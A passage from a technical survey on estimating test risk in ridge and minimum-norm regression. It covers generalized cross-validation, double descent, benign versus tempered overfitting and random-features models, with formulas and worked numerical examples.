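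| Flowers-102, 50 layers | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, 101 layers | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The eigenvalue predictor did worse even though Wei and colleagues had fitted its two constants, a signal strength and a noise level, to the measured risks. The correlation between the length of β̂ and the risk had the wrong sign because the length grows with n, while the risk falls.

Wei and colleagues also explain why GCV does not need the noise variance σ². Label noise is equivalent to an additional feature with almost no variance and a very large coefficient. Ridge regression cannot learn this feature's contribution, so GCV can account for the noise in the same way as any other signal the fit has missed.

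These results are about regression on features from a fixed network. Fine-tuning, which trains all of the network's weights on the new data, gave lower classification error in the four cases compared, for example 15.9% instead of 19.0% on CIFAR-100. GCV predicts the risk of the kernel fit, not of the fine-tuned network. For random features, Atanasov and colleagues derive an analogue of GCV.

### Guarantees from 2026

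An analyst usually computes GCV for many penalties and picks the one with the lowest value. Because this choice depends on the same data, GCV must be accurate at all the penalties simultaneously, not just at each one separately. If GCV is within d of the test risk at every penalty considered, the chosen penalty has a risk at most 2d above the lowest available, since GCV can understate the risk of the chosen penalty by d and overstate that of the best one by d. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) and Stark and Dörnemann (2026) both control the largest difference between GCV and test risk across penalties, with risk defined for the given training sample.

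| | Shinkyu | Stark and Dörnemann |
|---|---|---|
| True function | Linear, apart from an error A that tends to zero | Linear |
| Penalties | From a negative lower limit, through zero, to a fixed maximum | A fixed interval of positive values |
| Ratio p/n | Tends to a limit other than 1 | Stays between two positive bounds |
| Eigenvalues of Σ | Between two positive bounds | Bounded above, can be zero |
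| Finite moments of features and noise | Slightly more than four | Four |
| Largest difference | Tends to zero | Of order n^(−1/2) |

Shinkyu allows negative penalties because the best penalty can be zero or below when p > n.

Shinkyu's theorem covers misspecified models only if A vanishes as the data grow. In the running example A stays at 0.5, but the unmodelled signal is independent of the features, so we can count it as noise and apply the theorems for linear functions. Those theorems do not apply to a nonlinear function of the included features with a fixed A. Shinkyu credits a 2022 paper by Patil and co-authors with a result for such functions that needs labels with slightly more than four finite moments. Shinkyu's theorem needs only two. It covers, for instance, a linear function plus a spike of height p that occurs with probability 1/p³. The spike's mean square is 1/p, which vanishes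 as p grows, even though its fourth moment is p and grows without bound.

Stark and Dörnemann found that a 2021 consistency proof by Patil, Wei, Rinaldo and Tibshirani adapts a lemma that is false as stated. According to the lemma, averages of certain centred random quantities tend to zero. In Stark and Dörnemann's counterexample, all n quantities equal the same random sign, so the average is always 1 or −1. The 2021 conclusion may well be correct, but its proof needs further justification. So does Shinkyu's proof, which relies on the 2021 paper for the linear part of the problem.

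The rate n^(−1/2) leaves considerable uncertainty at moderate n. In the least-squares example, if the noise and the unmodelled signal are Gaussian, GCV has a standard deviation of about 0.23 around its mean of 2.00. With a hundred times as many examples and parameters, the standard deviation falls to 0.023. In this Gaussian case, with the inputs fixed, the training error is independent of the estimation error, so GCV cannot show whether a particular fit has an unusually low or high estimation error for those inputs. GCV approaches the risk of the individual fit only because, in large problems, nearly all samples give about the same risk.

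### Correlated examples

GCV can fail badly if the examples are not independent. Suppose a data set of 200 rows contains 100 distinct examples, each recorded twice with the same label, with p = 50, σ² = 1 and a well-specified model. The fit is the same as with 100 examples, so its training error averages 0.5 and its test risk is 2.02. But tr S/n is 50/200, so GCV gives 0.5/0.75² = 0.89, which is less than the label noise. Leaving out single rows does not help, as with repeated measurements of one patient. Leaving out whole groups solves the problem if the analyst knows which rows belong together.

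In time series, each example is correlated with many others and there are no separate groups. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, derive the test risk for Gaussian inputs with arbitrary correlations between examples. They show that ordinary GCV fails and that earlier corrections of it are not exact in high dimensions. In their simulations with strongly correlated examples, some of these corrections overestimated the test risk and others underestimated it. Their own version, CorrGCV, matched the measured risk.

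CorrGCV requires the noise to have the same correlations as the inputs. We can see why by changing the example so that the two copies of each input have independent label noise. If the model also omits a part of the signal that has variance A and is the same for both copies, the expected training error is 0.5A + 0.75σ² and the test risk is 2.02A + 1.51σ². To get the test risk from the training error, we would have to multiply the omitted signal's contribution by about 4 and the noise's by about 2, but we observe only their sum. Atanasov and colleagues find a similar obstacle to any estimator of this kind when the noise and the inputs have different correlations.

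Test points can also be correlated with the training data, as when a forecaster tests a model on the days immediately after the training period. The error on those days underestimates the error of longer forecasts. If the correlations are known, a further extension of GCV can account for this.

### A different test distribution

GCV estimates the risk on new examples from the training distribution. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) distinguishes two ways the test distribution can differ from it. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the label does not, and under regression shift, that relation changes.

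If the 50 included features in the least-squares example have twice the variance in the test data, the estimation error doubles from 0.503 to 1.007. The test risk rises to 2.51, while GCV remains at 2.00. A sample of unlabelled test inputs is enough to correct for this. The analyst can estimate their covariance Σ′ and compute the estimation variance as 1.5 Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ′)/n, where 1.5 is the noise level estimated from the residuals. The correction fails if the shift also changes the unmodelled signal.

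Regression shift is harder, because the old data contain no information about the new relation. The shift can also change the best penalty, typically to a smaller one. In the ridge example with p = 2n and ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1, the lowest test risk on the training distribution is 1.78, at λ = 2, and GCV finds this penalty when n is large. If every coefficient is twice as large in the test data, the same fit has a risk of 4.34. The best penalty is then about 0.5, with a risk of 4.18. To find it, the analyst needs labelled examples from the new distribution or some knowledge of how the relation has changed.

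### Early stopping

Many practitioners regularise by stopping gradient descent early instead of adding a penalty. GCV gives a wrong estimate of test risk in this case. We can still compute it for squared loss, because the fitted values after any number of steps are linear in the labels, which lets us compute tr S.

The leave-one-out identity for ridge regression holds because adding an example whose label equals the current prediction does not move the minimiser. With gradient descent this example would have moved the parameters at earlier steps, when the prediction was different. After one step from β = 0, the residual is

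yᵢ − ŷᵢ = e₋ᵢ − Sᵢᵢyᵢ,

where e₋ᵢ is again the leave-one-out error. For ridge regression the last term is Sᵢᵢe₋ᵢ. The example has moved its own fitted value in proportion to its error before the step, which was the whole label.

Take independent features with variance 1, p = 2n, ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1, and a single step that adds (0.25/n)Xᵀy to the parameters. For large n, the training error is 0.5625 and tr S/n is 0.5, so the GCV estimate is 2.25, while the test risk is 1.81.

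Patil and colleagues prove that this failure is general. In a well-specified model with independent Gaussian features, as n and p grow together and the steps become small, GCV does not converge to the test risk for almost any training time. With p > n it tends to infinity as training continues, although the risk remains finite. In a simulation with n = 3,000, p = 6,000, ‖β*‖ = 5 and σ = 1, it deviated widely from the true risk. (The paper gives the risk after unlimited training as ‖β*‖² + σ², which would be 26 here. That is the risk of always predicting zero. Gradient descent tends to the minimum-norm solution, whose risk is about 14.5.)

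Patil and colleagues prove that exact leave-one-out cross-validation is still accurate, uniformly throughout training, even if the true function is nonlinear, provided the features and noise do not have heavy tails. They also give a way to compute it that takes less computation than n separate training runs. One can also construct prediction intervals from the spread of the individual leave-one-out errors.

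### Zero training error

If the model interpolates, the training error is 0, tr S equals n, and GCV is 0/0. A tiny positive penalty does not solve the problem numerically, since the computer then divides one rounding error by another. The kernel form has no such difficulty because the powers of λ have already cancelled. Setting λ = 0 in it gives the limit that Shinkyu uses as the definition,

GCV(0) = (1/n) yᵀ(G/n)⁻²y / [(1/n) Tr (G/n)⁻¹]².

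If the only training example has features (1, 1) and label 2, then G = 2 and GCV(0) = 1/(1/2)² = 4. This is the squared leave-one-out error, because the prediction is zero without the example. With p = 2n, independent features of variance 1 and ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1, GCV(0) tends to 2.5 as n grows, which is the test risk of the minimum-norm fit.

Even when the residuals are all zero, the size of the parameters needed to fit the labels still contains information about the test risk. The formula becomes unreliable near p = n, where G/n has eigenvalues close to zero. Shinkyu's theorem excludes that case, and Stark and Dörnemann exclude λ = 0.

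### Optimism as a measure of complexity

Instead of correcting for the gap between test risk and training error, one can use it to measure how complex a model is. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* multiplies the optimism by n/(2σ²). For a well-specified least-squares fit with n much larger than p, the result is the number of parameters. In a misspecified model it is approximately

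p + E[η(x)² xᵀΣ⁻¹x]/σ²,

so it depends on the true function as well as on the model. Consider a straight line through the origin, which has one parameter, and a standard normal input. If the true function is linear, the scaled optimism is 1. If it is max(x, 0), the scaled optimism is 8.5 when σ² = 0.1 and 76 when σ² = 0.01. A count of 76 parameters for a straight line seems odd as a description of the line, but it correctly describes the gap between the two errors.

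The same paper states that optimism can be negative for ridge regression. This seems to be because its formula for the training error includes the penalty λ‖β‖². Without the penalty in the training error, the expected optimism cannot be negative. The earlier argument with a second training sample still holds, because the two fits have the same expected penalty.

The paper also compares neural networks with kernel models. Its simulations used 1,000 training examples and true functions that ranged from a multiple of the ReLU function, max(x, 0), to a straight line. A small network with 50 hidden ReLU units had a scaled optimism close to that of a correctly specified linear model. Regression with the network's tangent kernel, which treats the network as linear in its parameters, had a higher scaled optimism, except when the true function was zero. The network's scaled optimism also increased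 with the noise variance, while that of the kernel and linear models did not. This supports the view that a trained network is not just a kernel model, but the test favoured the network because the true functions were built from ReLUs.

The order was reversed on real data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. The network's optimism grew substantially over 10,000 passes through the data and ended above that of the tangent kernel and ridge regression, while the linear model's stayed near zero. The network's optimism therefore depended on how long it had trained, which its architecture and parameter count do not reflect.

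## Models that fit the training data exactly

When p > n and there is no penalty, the minimum-norm fit has zero training error, even if the labels are pure noise. The training error therefore contains none of the variance, approximation error or label noise. All three remain in the test risk, and we can compute them by letting λ tend to zero in the ridge formulas.

### The minimum-norm limit

The effective ridge κ solves κ(1 − df1(κ)/n) = λ. As λ tends to zero, one of the two factors on the left must vanish. For p < n it is κ. For p > n it cannot be κ, because df1 would then approach p, which exceeds n, and the left side would be negative. The other factor vanishes instead, so κ tends to the positive solution of

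df1(κ) = n.

The fit is therefore regularised although nobody chose a penalty. The regularisation comes from taking the shortest of the solutions that interpolate.

If Σ = I, then df1 = p/(1 + κ), so κ = p/n − 1 and df2/n = n/p. With ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1, the formula for the test risk becomes

[(1 − n/p)² + 1]/(1 − n/p) = 1 + (1 − n/p) + 1/(p/n − 1).

The last two terms, the squared bias and the variance for given training inputs, sum to the excess risk. The table lists the limits for large n, including the least-squares values for p < n.

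| p/n | Training error | Label noise | Squared bias | Variance | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 10.00 | 11.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.01 |

None of the interpolating fits beats a model that always predicts zero, which has a test risk of 2. Hastie and colleagues show that this holds whenever ‖β*‖² ≤ σ² and the features are isotropic. With a stronger signal, ‖β*‖² = 5, interpolation beats the zero predictor once p exceeds 1.25n. Its test risk reaches a minimum of 4.47 at p ≈ 1.81n, compared with 6 for the zero predictor. Beyond that point, bias rises faster than variance falls.

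### Why the test risk peaks at p = n

As p grows, the test risk rises to a peak at p = n and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and Hastie and colleagues credit Belkin and co-authors with pointing it out in 2018 for neural networks and other popular methods. In the table, the pattern is entirely due to the variance.

For given inputs, the variance is (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ). With Σ = I, this is σ²/n times the sum of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues s of the sample covariance, so the smallest eigenvalues contribute most. For large n, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about (1 − √(p/n))², which is 0.0026 at p = 0.9n, 0.0024 at p = 1.1n, 0.17 at p = 2n and 1 at p = 4n. At p = 1.1n, noise therefore gives the fitted parameters a variance of about 420σ²/n along the worst direction. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) also attributes the peak to the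 pseudoinverse amplifying the smallest singular values of X, which approach zero at p = n.

Adding features beyond p = n reduces the variance because the noise in each label has less effect on predictions at new inputs. When p is much larger than n, each training input has a squared length of about p and is nearly orthogonal to the others. To fit the noise εᵢ in one label, the minimum-norm solution adds about εᵢxᵢ/p to the parameters. This changes the prediction at xᵢ by about εᵢ, but it changes the prediction at a new input x₀ by only εᵢx₀ᵀxᵢ/p, which has variance σ²/p. The noise in all n labels together contributes σ²n/p, or 0.10σ² at p = 10n, close to the exact limit of 0.11σ².

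Hastie and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking length of the fitted parameter vector β̂. When X has more columns, smaller parameters can reproduce the same labels. For the example in the table, their formula gives an average squared length ‖β̂‖² of 10.9 at p = 1.1n, 1.5 at p = 2n and 0.21 at p = 10n.

For other covariances, the number of parameters alone does not determine the peak's location. The variance is large when df2 is close to n, which can happen even if p is far larger than n. Suppose there are n directions of variance 1 and a very large number of weak directions whose variances sum to 0.01n. Then κ ≈ 0.105 and df2/n ≈ 0.82, so the label noise contributes a variance of 4.5σ². The strong directions alone would put the model exactly at the threshold, and the weak ones regularise too little to move it far from there. A risk curve can also have several peaks. *The Zero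 Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* obtains extra peaks from structured zeros in X, and random features can also add peaks.

A penalty removes the peak. In the isotropic example with p = n, the best ridge penalty, λ = 1, reduces the test risk from infinity to 1.62. The peak therefore comes from fitting p = n parameters without a penalty, not from having that many parameters.

Something similar seems to hold for neural networks, although *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that a complete theory of double descent is still lacking outside tractable models such as linear regression and kernel methods. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Near the interpolation threshold, individual networks had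 an average test cross-entropy loss of 8.66, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability yields a loss of 2.30. At the same width, averaging the predicted probabilities of networks sampled approximately from a Bayesian posterior also gave a loss of 2.30. The formulas for squared error do not apply directly to cross-entropy, but the result supports the view that the peak comes from the choice of one particular fit.

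### When more features reduce the approximation error

In the isotropic example the model is well specified at every p, so there is no approximation error for additional features to remove. Hastie and colleagues also study the more realistic case in which the label depends on many independent features and the model includes p of them. The omitted features act as extra noise of variance A. For p > n, the test risk is

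σ² + A + (r² − A)(1 − n/p) + (σ² + A)/(p/n − 1),

where r² is the variance of the whole signal. They let A fall as r²(1 + p/n)^(−a), so that a larger exponent a means that the first features are more informative. The table uses σ² = 1, r² = 5 and a = 1.5, one of the cases that they plot.

| p/n | Approximation error A | Squared bias | Variance | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predicts zero) | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
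| 0.1 | 4.33 | 0 | 0.59 | 5.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0 | 3.72 | 7.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.91 | 0 | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 26.4 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 5.94 |
| 3.5 | 0.52 | 3.20 | 0.61 | 5.33 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 4.38 | 0.13 | 5.64 |

The lowest test risk is now at p ≈ 3.5n, well beyond the threshold. Additional features reduce the variance by spreading the noise over more parameters and leaving less unmodelled signal to act as noise. The training error is zero from p = n onwards, so it does not reflect the fall in A from 1.64 to 0.14.

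Interpolation has only a modest advantage in this example, and a ridge penalty does better. At p = n, where the minimum-norm fit has infinite risk, the best ridge penalty gives a test risk of about 4.68. Hastie and colleagues find that the optimally tuned ridge fit dominates the minimum-norm fit at every p/n in this model, and that the ridge fit's risk is lowest around p = n.

Interpolation does better in their latent-space model, where the label depends on a few hidden variables and each feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. A new feature then adds information about the same hidden variables, instead of another parameter to learn. The test risk falls as p grows beyond n and is lowest as p/n tends to infinity. With many features, the best ridge penalty tends to zero, so interpolating is optimal.

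### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

With isotropic features, an interpolating fit can have small variance only if it loses most of the signal. At p = 10n, the variance is 0.11, but the squared bias is 0.90. An interpolating fit can predict well if a few strong feature directions contain the signal and many weak ones absorb the noise.

Suppose that n = 200 and ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1. Five features have variance 1 and contain all of the signal, while 20,000 others have variance 0.001 and no effect on the label. Solving df1(κ) = n gives κ ≈ 0.10, so the average fit keeps 91% of the signal. Variance makes up about 3% of the test risk (df2/n ≈ 0.030). The interpolating fit reproduces all the noise in the 200 labels, but its test risk is 1.04, close to the 1.03 of least squares on the five useful features alone.

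Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, gave conditions for this to happen. They order the eigenvalues s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of Σ and define two effective ranks of the directions after the k-th:

r_k = (Σ_{j>k} sⱼ)/s_{k+1}, R_k = (Σ_{j>k} sⱼ)²/Σ_{j>k} sⱼ².

If all the remaining eigenvalues are equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, label noise contributes

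σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the excess risk, provided k* is a small enough fraction of n. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* parameters, and the second is the cost of hiding the noise in the other directions. In the example, k* is 5 unless b exceeds 100, and R₅ is 20,000. The sum is 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.035, and the ridge formulas give 0.031.

They call a sequence of covariances benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all tend to zero. When the largest eigenvalue is 1, r₀ is the total variance, which would shrink the signal too much if it were large compared with n. Their theorem assumes a well-specified model and features that are combinations of independent, light-tailed variables.

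Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) added two other possibilities in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They call the case benign when the excess risk of a learning procedure tends to zero as n grows, tempered when it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic when it tends to infinity.

Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, express the effect of label noise through v = df2/n alone. From the formula for the test risk, label noise contributes a variance of

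σ²v/(1 − v).

The variance is benign if v tends to 0, tempered if v tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and catastrophic if v tends to 1. For isotropic features, v = n/p, so the variance is tempered at any fixed ratio p/n above 1. If p/n tends to infinity, the variance is benign, but the bias prevents the overfitting as a whole from being benign.

We can find the limit of v for an infinite list of eigenvalues from how fast df1 changes with κ. A 1% increase in κ lowers df1 by about 1% of df1 − df2. If sⱼ = j^(−α) with α > 1, about κ^(−1/α) eigenvalues are above κ. df1 is proportional to this number, so a 1% increase in κ lowers df1 by (1/α)%. Hence df1 − df2 = df1/α. With df1 = n, this gives v = 1 − 1/α and a variance of (α − 1)σ², the value that Mallinar and colleagues found. The same method works for faster and slower decay.

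| Eigenvalues | Limit of df2/n | Limit of the variance | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(j log²(j + 1)) | 0 | 0 | Benign |
| j^(−α), α > 1 | 1 − 1/α | (α − 1)σ² | Tempered |
| e^(−j/τ) | 1 | Infinite, growing like σ²n/τ | Catastrophic |

Fast decay is harmful because it leaves too few weak directions across which to spread the noise. But the eigenvalues must also have a finite sum, and few fixed spectra meet both requirements. Among spectra of the form j^(−α) log^(−b)(j + 1), Bartlett and colleagues show that only those with α = 1 and b > 1 are benign. Even then, the variance falls only like 1/log n. For the first row of the table, it is still several per cent of the label noise with a million examples.

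Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain if the number of features, p, grows with n. When the eigenvalues decay exponentially but every direction also has a small additional variance, Bartlett and colleagues require only that p grow faster than n and that the total added variance be small compared with n but not exponentially small. Mallinar and colleagues instead let n grow while the problem, including the input dimension, stays fixed, and argue that this is closer to practice. The two papers therefore disagree less than it might seem about how common benign overfitting is.

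In that setting, they found that Gaussian kernels overfit catastrophically, while Laplace kernels and the tangent kernels of ReLU networks are tempered, with an excess risk inversely proportional to the input dimension. They also trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 images in two classes, with some labels flipped. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and approached a positive value as n grew, so these networks were tempered. Networks whose training they stopped early were benign.

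Small changes in the covariance can change the risk substantially. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and n² directions have variance 1/n². This spectrum is benign, with v close to 2/n. If n of the small variances are raised to 1/n, no eigenvalue changes by more than 1/n, yet v tends to 0.146 and the variance term to 0.17σ². Imanov and colleagues give an example with this limit and show that closeness in the usual matrix norms does not guarantee similar risks. However, changing the covariance in only k directions changes v by at most 3k/n, however large the change. In their simulations of a network after one step of feature learning, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance changed by a factor of more than 100, while v changed by less than 0.04. The number of eigenvalues near κ is what matters, because the fit already uses directions with much larger eigenvalues fully and ignores those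 with much smaller ones.

All these results concern the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters, and the conditions can differ for other ways of interpolating. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that if one minimises the sum of absolute values instead, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian inputs and not for others, or the reverse. Simulations with Gaussian inputs are then a poor guide to other inputs. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a result that overfitting with interpolating weighted averages of the labels can be benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on how quickly the weights fall with distance.

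The training error is zero in all three cases. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) similarly argues that, in classification, every interpolating model stores the same amount of label noise, and benign and tempered overfitting differ only in how much of that noise affects predictions at new inputs.

### Alignment between the signal and the strongest direction

The variance due to label noise depends only on the eigenvalues, but the bias also depends on the direction of β*. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, work out this dependence when the features have variance 1 + g in one direction and variance 1 in every other. They let n and p grow with a fixed ratio c = p/n, and then let c tend to infinity.

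If β* has length 1 and points along the strong direction, their formula for the excess risk simplifies to

c(c − 1)(1 + g)/(g + c)² + σ²/(c − 1).

The next table gives the first term for c = 100. The second term is 0.01σ² in every row.

| Extra variance g | Variance of the signal | Excess risk from the signal | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.94 | 97% |
| 100 | 101 | 25.0 | 25% |
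| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.01 | 0.000001% |

As c tends to infinity, the excess risk stays finite if g is fixed, grows without bound if g increases but more slowly than c², and tends to zero if g increases faster than c². Strengthening the signal direction can thus change overfitting from tempered to catastrophic and then to benign. If β* is perpendicular to the strong direction, the excess risk tends to 1 in every case. If β* is only partly aligned with that direction, overfitting cannot be benign, because the fit misses the perpendicular part entirely in the limit.

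"Catastrophic" means something different here than in the case of label noise. The variance from label noise tends to zero throughout, while shrinkage bias grows because the length of β* is fixed and the variance of the signal increases with g. If g is much larger than c but much smaller than c², the excess risk becomes arbitrarily large even though the share of the signal that the fit misses tends to zero. A ridge penalty is not expected to reduce shrinkage bias, and in the paper's simulations, penalties of various sizes did not remove the catastrophic range.

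Misspecification makes benign overfitting harder. Li and Sonthalia find that overfitting is never benign if the label depends on the spike and on the remaining variation with different coefficients, and the training and test data have the same distribution. They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on similar data and again found that alignment could raise or lower the test error, depending on these coefficients.

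### What training error a good estimator should have

Interpolation can be harmless or disastrous, so one can ask whether the best possible estimator would interpolate. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, answer this for problems with p ≥ n, Gaussian noise, fixed training inputs and a random β* drawn from a known prior with mean zero. In this setting, the Bayes estimator, which is the average of β* given the observed labels, has the lowest expected error on new data.

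Write β̂ for this estimator. Given the labels, X(β̂ − β*) averages to zero, so it is uncorrelated with the residuals y − Xβ̂. Expanding the noise y − Xβ* as the sum of the two gives

expected training error = σ² − (1/n)E‖X(β̂ − β*)‖².

As in the least-squares identity, the estimation error at the training inputs is subtracted. The optimal training error is therefore close to zero if even the best estimator can barely separate signal from noise at those inputs, and close to σ² if it can separate them almost perfectly.

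Two properties of the prior bound this training error. The first is the average squared signal at the training inputs,

V_π = (1/n)E‖Xβ*‖²,

which is unrelated to the estimation variance V. The second is the Fisher information of the signal,

J_π = (1/n)E‖∇log q(Xβ*)‖²,

where q is the probability density of the vector Xβ*. It is large if the density changes sharply over short distances. If the entries of Xβ* are independent Gaussians with variance ν², then V_π = ν² and J_π = 1/ν². For every other prior, V_π is larger than 1/J_π. Cheng and Barber prove that the training error of the Bayes estimator lies between

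σ⁴/(V_π + σ²) and σ⁴/(1/J_π + σ²).

Suppose, for example, that β* is Gaussian with average squared length 1, Σ = I, and p = 2n. For large n, V_π is 1 and J_π is 2, so 1/J_π is 0.5. The Bayes estimator for a Gaussian prior is ridge regression, here with λ = 2σ², so we can compute its errors from the ridge formulas.

| σ² | Lower bound, as a share of σ² | Best training error, as a share of σ² | Upper bound, as a share of σ² | Test risk of the best fit | Test risk of the minimum-norm fit |
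|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.5196 | 0.5200 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.674 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.667 | 1.781 | 2.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.952 | 10.96 | 20.50 |

In each row, the training error times the test risk, both at the best penalty, equals σ⁴, so the training error is below σ² by the same factor as the test risk is above it. This follows from the ridge formulas whenever β* is equally likely to point in any direction, even if Σ is not the identity.

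If σ² is well below 1/J_π, an estimator must memorise the training data to be near-optimal, with a training error of at most about J_πσ⁴, a small fraction of the noise. At σ² = 0.01, the best training error is only 2% of the noise. An analyst who knew σ² could raise the ridge penalty until the training error equalled 0.01, but the test risk would then be about 0.531, which is 0.011 above the optimum. Interpolating would raise it by only 0.0004. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) had already proved for Gaussian priors that the excess test risk from not fitting closely enough grows at least in proportion to the training error, whereas the excess from exact interpolation is only of order σ⁴.

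If σ² exceeds V_π, overfitting is harmful in that any estimator with a training error below σ² − V_π has a higher test risk than the best one. At σ² = 10, the training-error threshold is 9, and the minimum-norm fit has nearly twice the lowest possible test risk.

The thresholds depend on what is known about β*. Suppose we know which r of the p parameters can be nonzero, and r is less than n. The Bayes estimator is then close to least squares on those r features when the noise is small. Its training error is about σ²(1 − r/n), so with r = n/4 it should be three quarters of σ², however many irrelevant features the data contain. This prior has no density on the full parameter space, so Cheng and Barber calculate its training error separately. If the other parameters can differ slightly from zero, 1/J_π is small but positive, and memorising becomes necessary only once the noise is smaller still.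 Cheng and Barber reach a similar conclusion for priors in which a few parameters are large, but we don't know which, and the rest are tiny.

When σ² lies between 1/J_π and V_π, no simple rule gives the ratio of the best estimator's training error to σ². Suppose that each entry of Xβ* is very close to either −1 or 1. With σ² = 0.1, the best estimator nearly always identifies the correct value, and its training error is close to σ². With σ² = 1, it often fails to, and its training error is a little more than half of σ². With much more noise, the ratio approaches 1 again. Cheng and Barber leave open whether this middle range has a simpler description.

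Even when interpolating is harmful, it may raise the test risk only slightly. Their lower bound on the excess over the best test risk is the squared difference between the square roots of the two training errors, divided by the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance after the features have been rescaled so that Σ = I. For large n that eigenvalue is about (1 + √(p/n))², so the bound is weak when p is much larger than n. In the example with five useful features and 20,000 weak ones, least squares on the five has an expected training error of 0.975. Interpolating reduces this to zero, and the lower bound on the excess test risk is only about 0.975/121 ≈ 0.008. The actual difference in test risk is 0.014, so the two fits predict almost equally well.

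## Separating the variance due to samples, label noise and random features

In the models so far, only the training sample was random. Neural networks also start from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data make different predictions. The random-features model is a simple regression model with this extra randomness, and several groups have used it to work out which source of randomness causes the peak in test risk at p = n.

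### A network with a frozen first layer

The model is a two-layer network. The first layer has p units, and unit j computes g(wⱼᵀx) from an input x with d entries, where g is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The weights wⱼ are random and stay fixed during training, which fits only the p weights of the second layer by ridge regression on the units' outputs. For a given first layer, this is a linear model with p features. But p no longer depends on the input dimension d, so we can enlarge the model without changing the data.

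d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, use this model to represent networks whose weights barely move during training. The random layer then plays the part of the random starting weights. The fitted predictor depends on three independent random quantities, which are the training inputs, the label noise and the first layer.

*What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020) studies a version that is easier to calculate with. Its units are linear, g(u) = u, and their weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so p can be at most d. The layer projects each input onto a random p-dimensional subspace. Suppose the true function is f*(x) = θᵀx with ‖θ‖² = 1, and the entries of x are independent with variance 1.

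### Good and bad draws of the layer

When d = 2 and p = 1, the layer is a single random direction in the plane. If that direction is parallel to θ, the model can represent f* exactly. If it is perpendicular to θ, the model cannot represent any part of f*, and the approximation error A is 1. The average of A over all directions is 1/2.

Once a network's layer is fixed, all of A is approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. Mei and Montanari (2019) note in *The generalization error of random features regression* that as n grows, both the excess risk and the training error minus the label noise converge to the approximation error. A poor draw of the layer therefore also shows up in the training error if n is large enough.

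Now average over draws as well. With unlimited data, each network predicts with the projection of θ onto its own direction, and the average of these projections is θ/2. The average prediction has a squared error of 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is variance between draws. In general, the approximation error averages 1 − p/d and splits into

a bias of (1 − p/d)² and a variance of (p/d)(1 − p/d).

The training error with unlimited data contains both parts, so it includes the variance due to the layer but not the variance due to the training sample.

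In high dimensions, nearly all random layers miss about the same amount of the signal. With d = 100 and p = 50, for example, A has mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. The layers' predictions still differ because each layer misses a different part of the signal.

### Three meanings of bias

As an example, let d = 2n and p = 0.9n, with label noise σ² = 0.1 and no ridge penalty. For a fixed layer, the model is least squares with omitted features. The approximation error is 0.55, and in the proportional limit the test risk is (0.1 + 0.55)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.5. The next table splits the excess risk of 6.4 under three conventions.

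| Bias is the error after averaging over | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 5.50 | 0.90 |
| Label noise and inputs | 0.55 | 5.85 |
| Label noise, inputs and layer | 0.30 | 6.10 |

Mei and Montanari use the first convention and prove that both bias and variance diverge at p = n as the penalty tends to zero. Rocks and Mehta use the second, holding only the layer fixed, and find a finite bias. d'Ascoli and colleagues use the third. They accept counting the layer's effect as bias for a given set of features but object to it when the layer represents random starting weights.

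It is more useful to count the effect of the random layer as variance when one can train the network again from other starting weights, because one can then average the effect away. Someone who must use one particular network cannot do this.

### Splitting the variance in sequence

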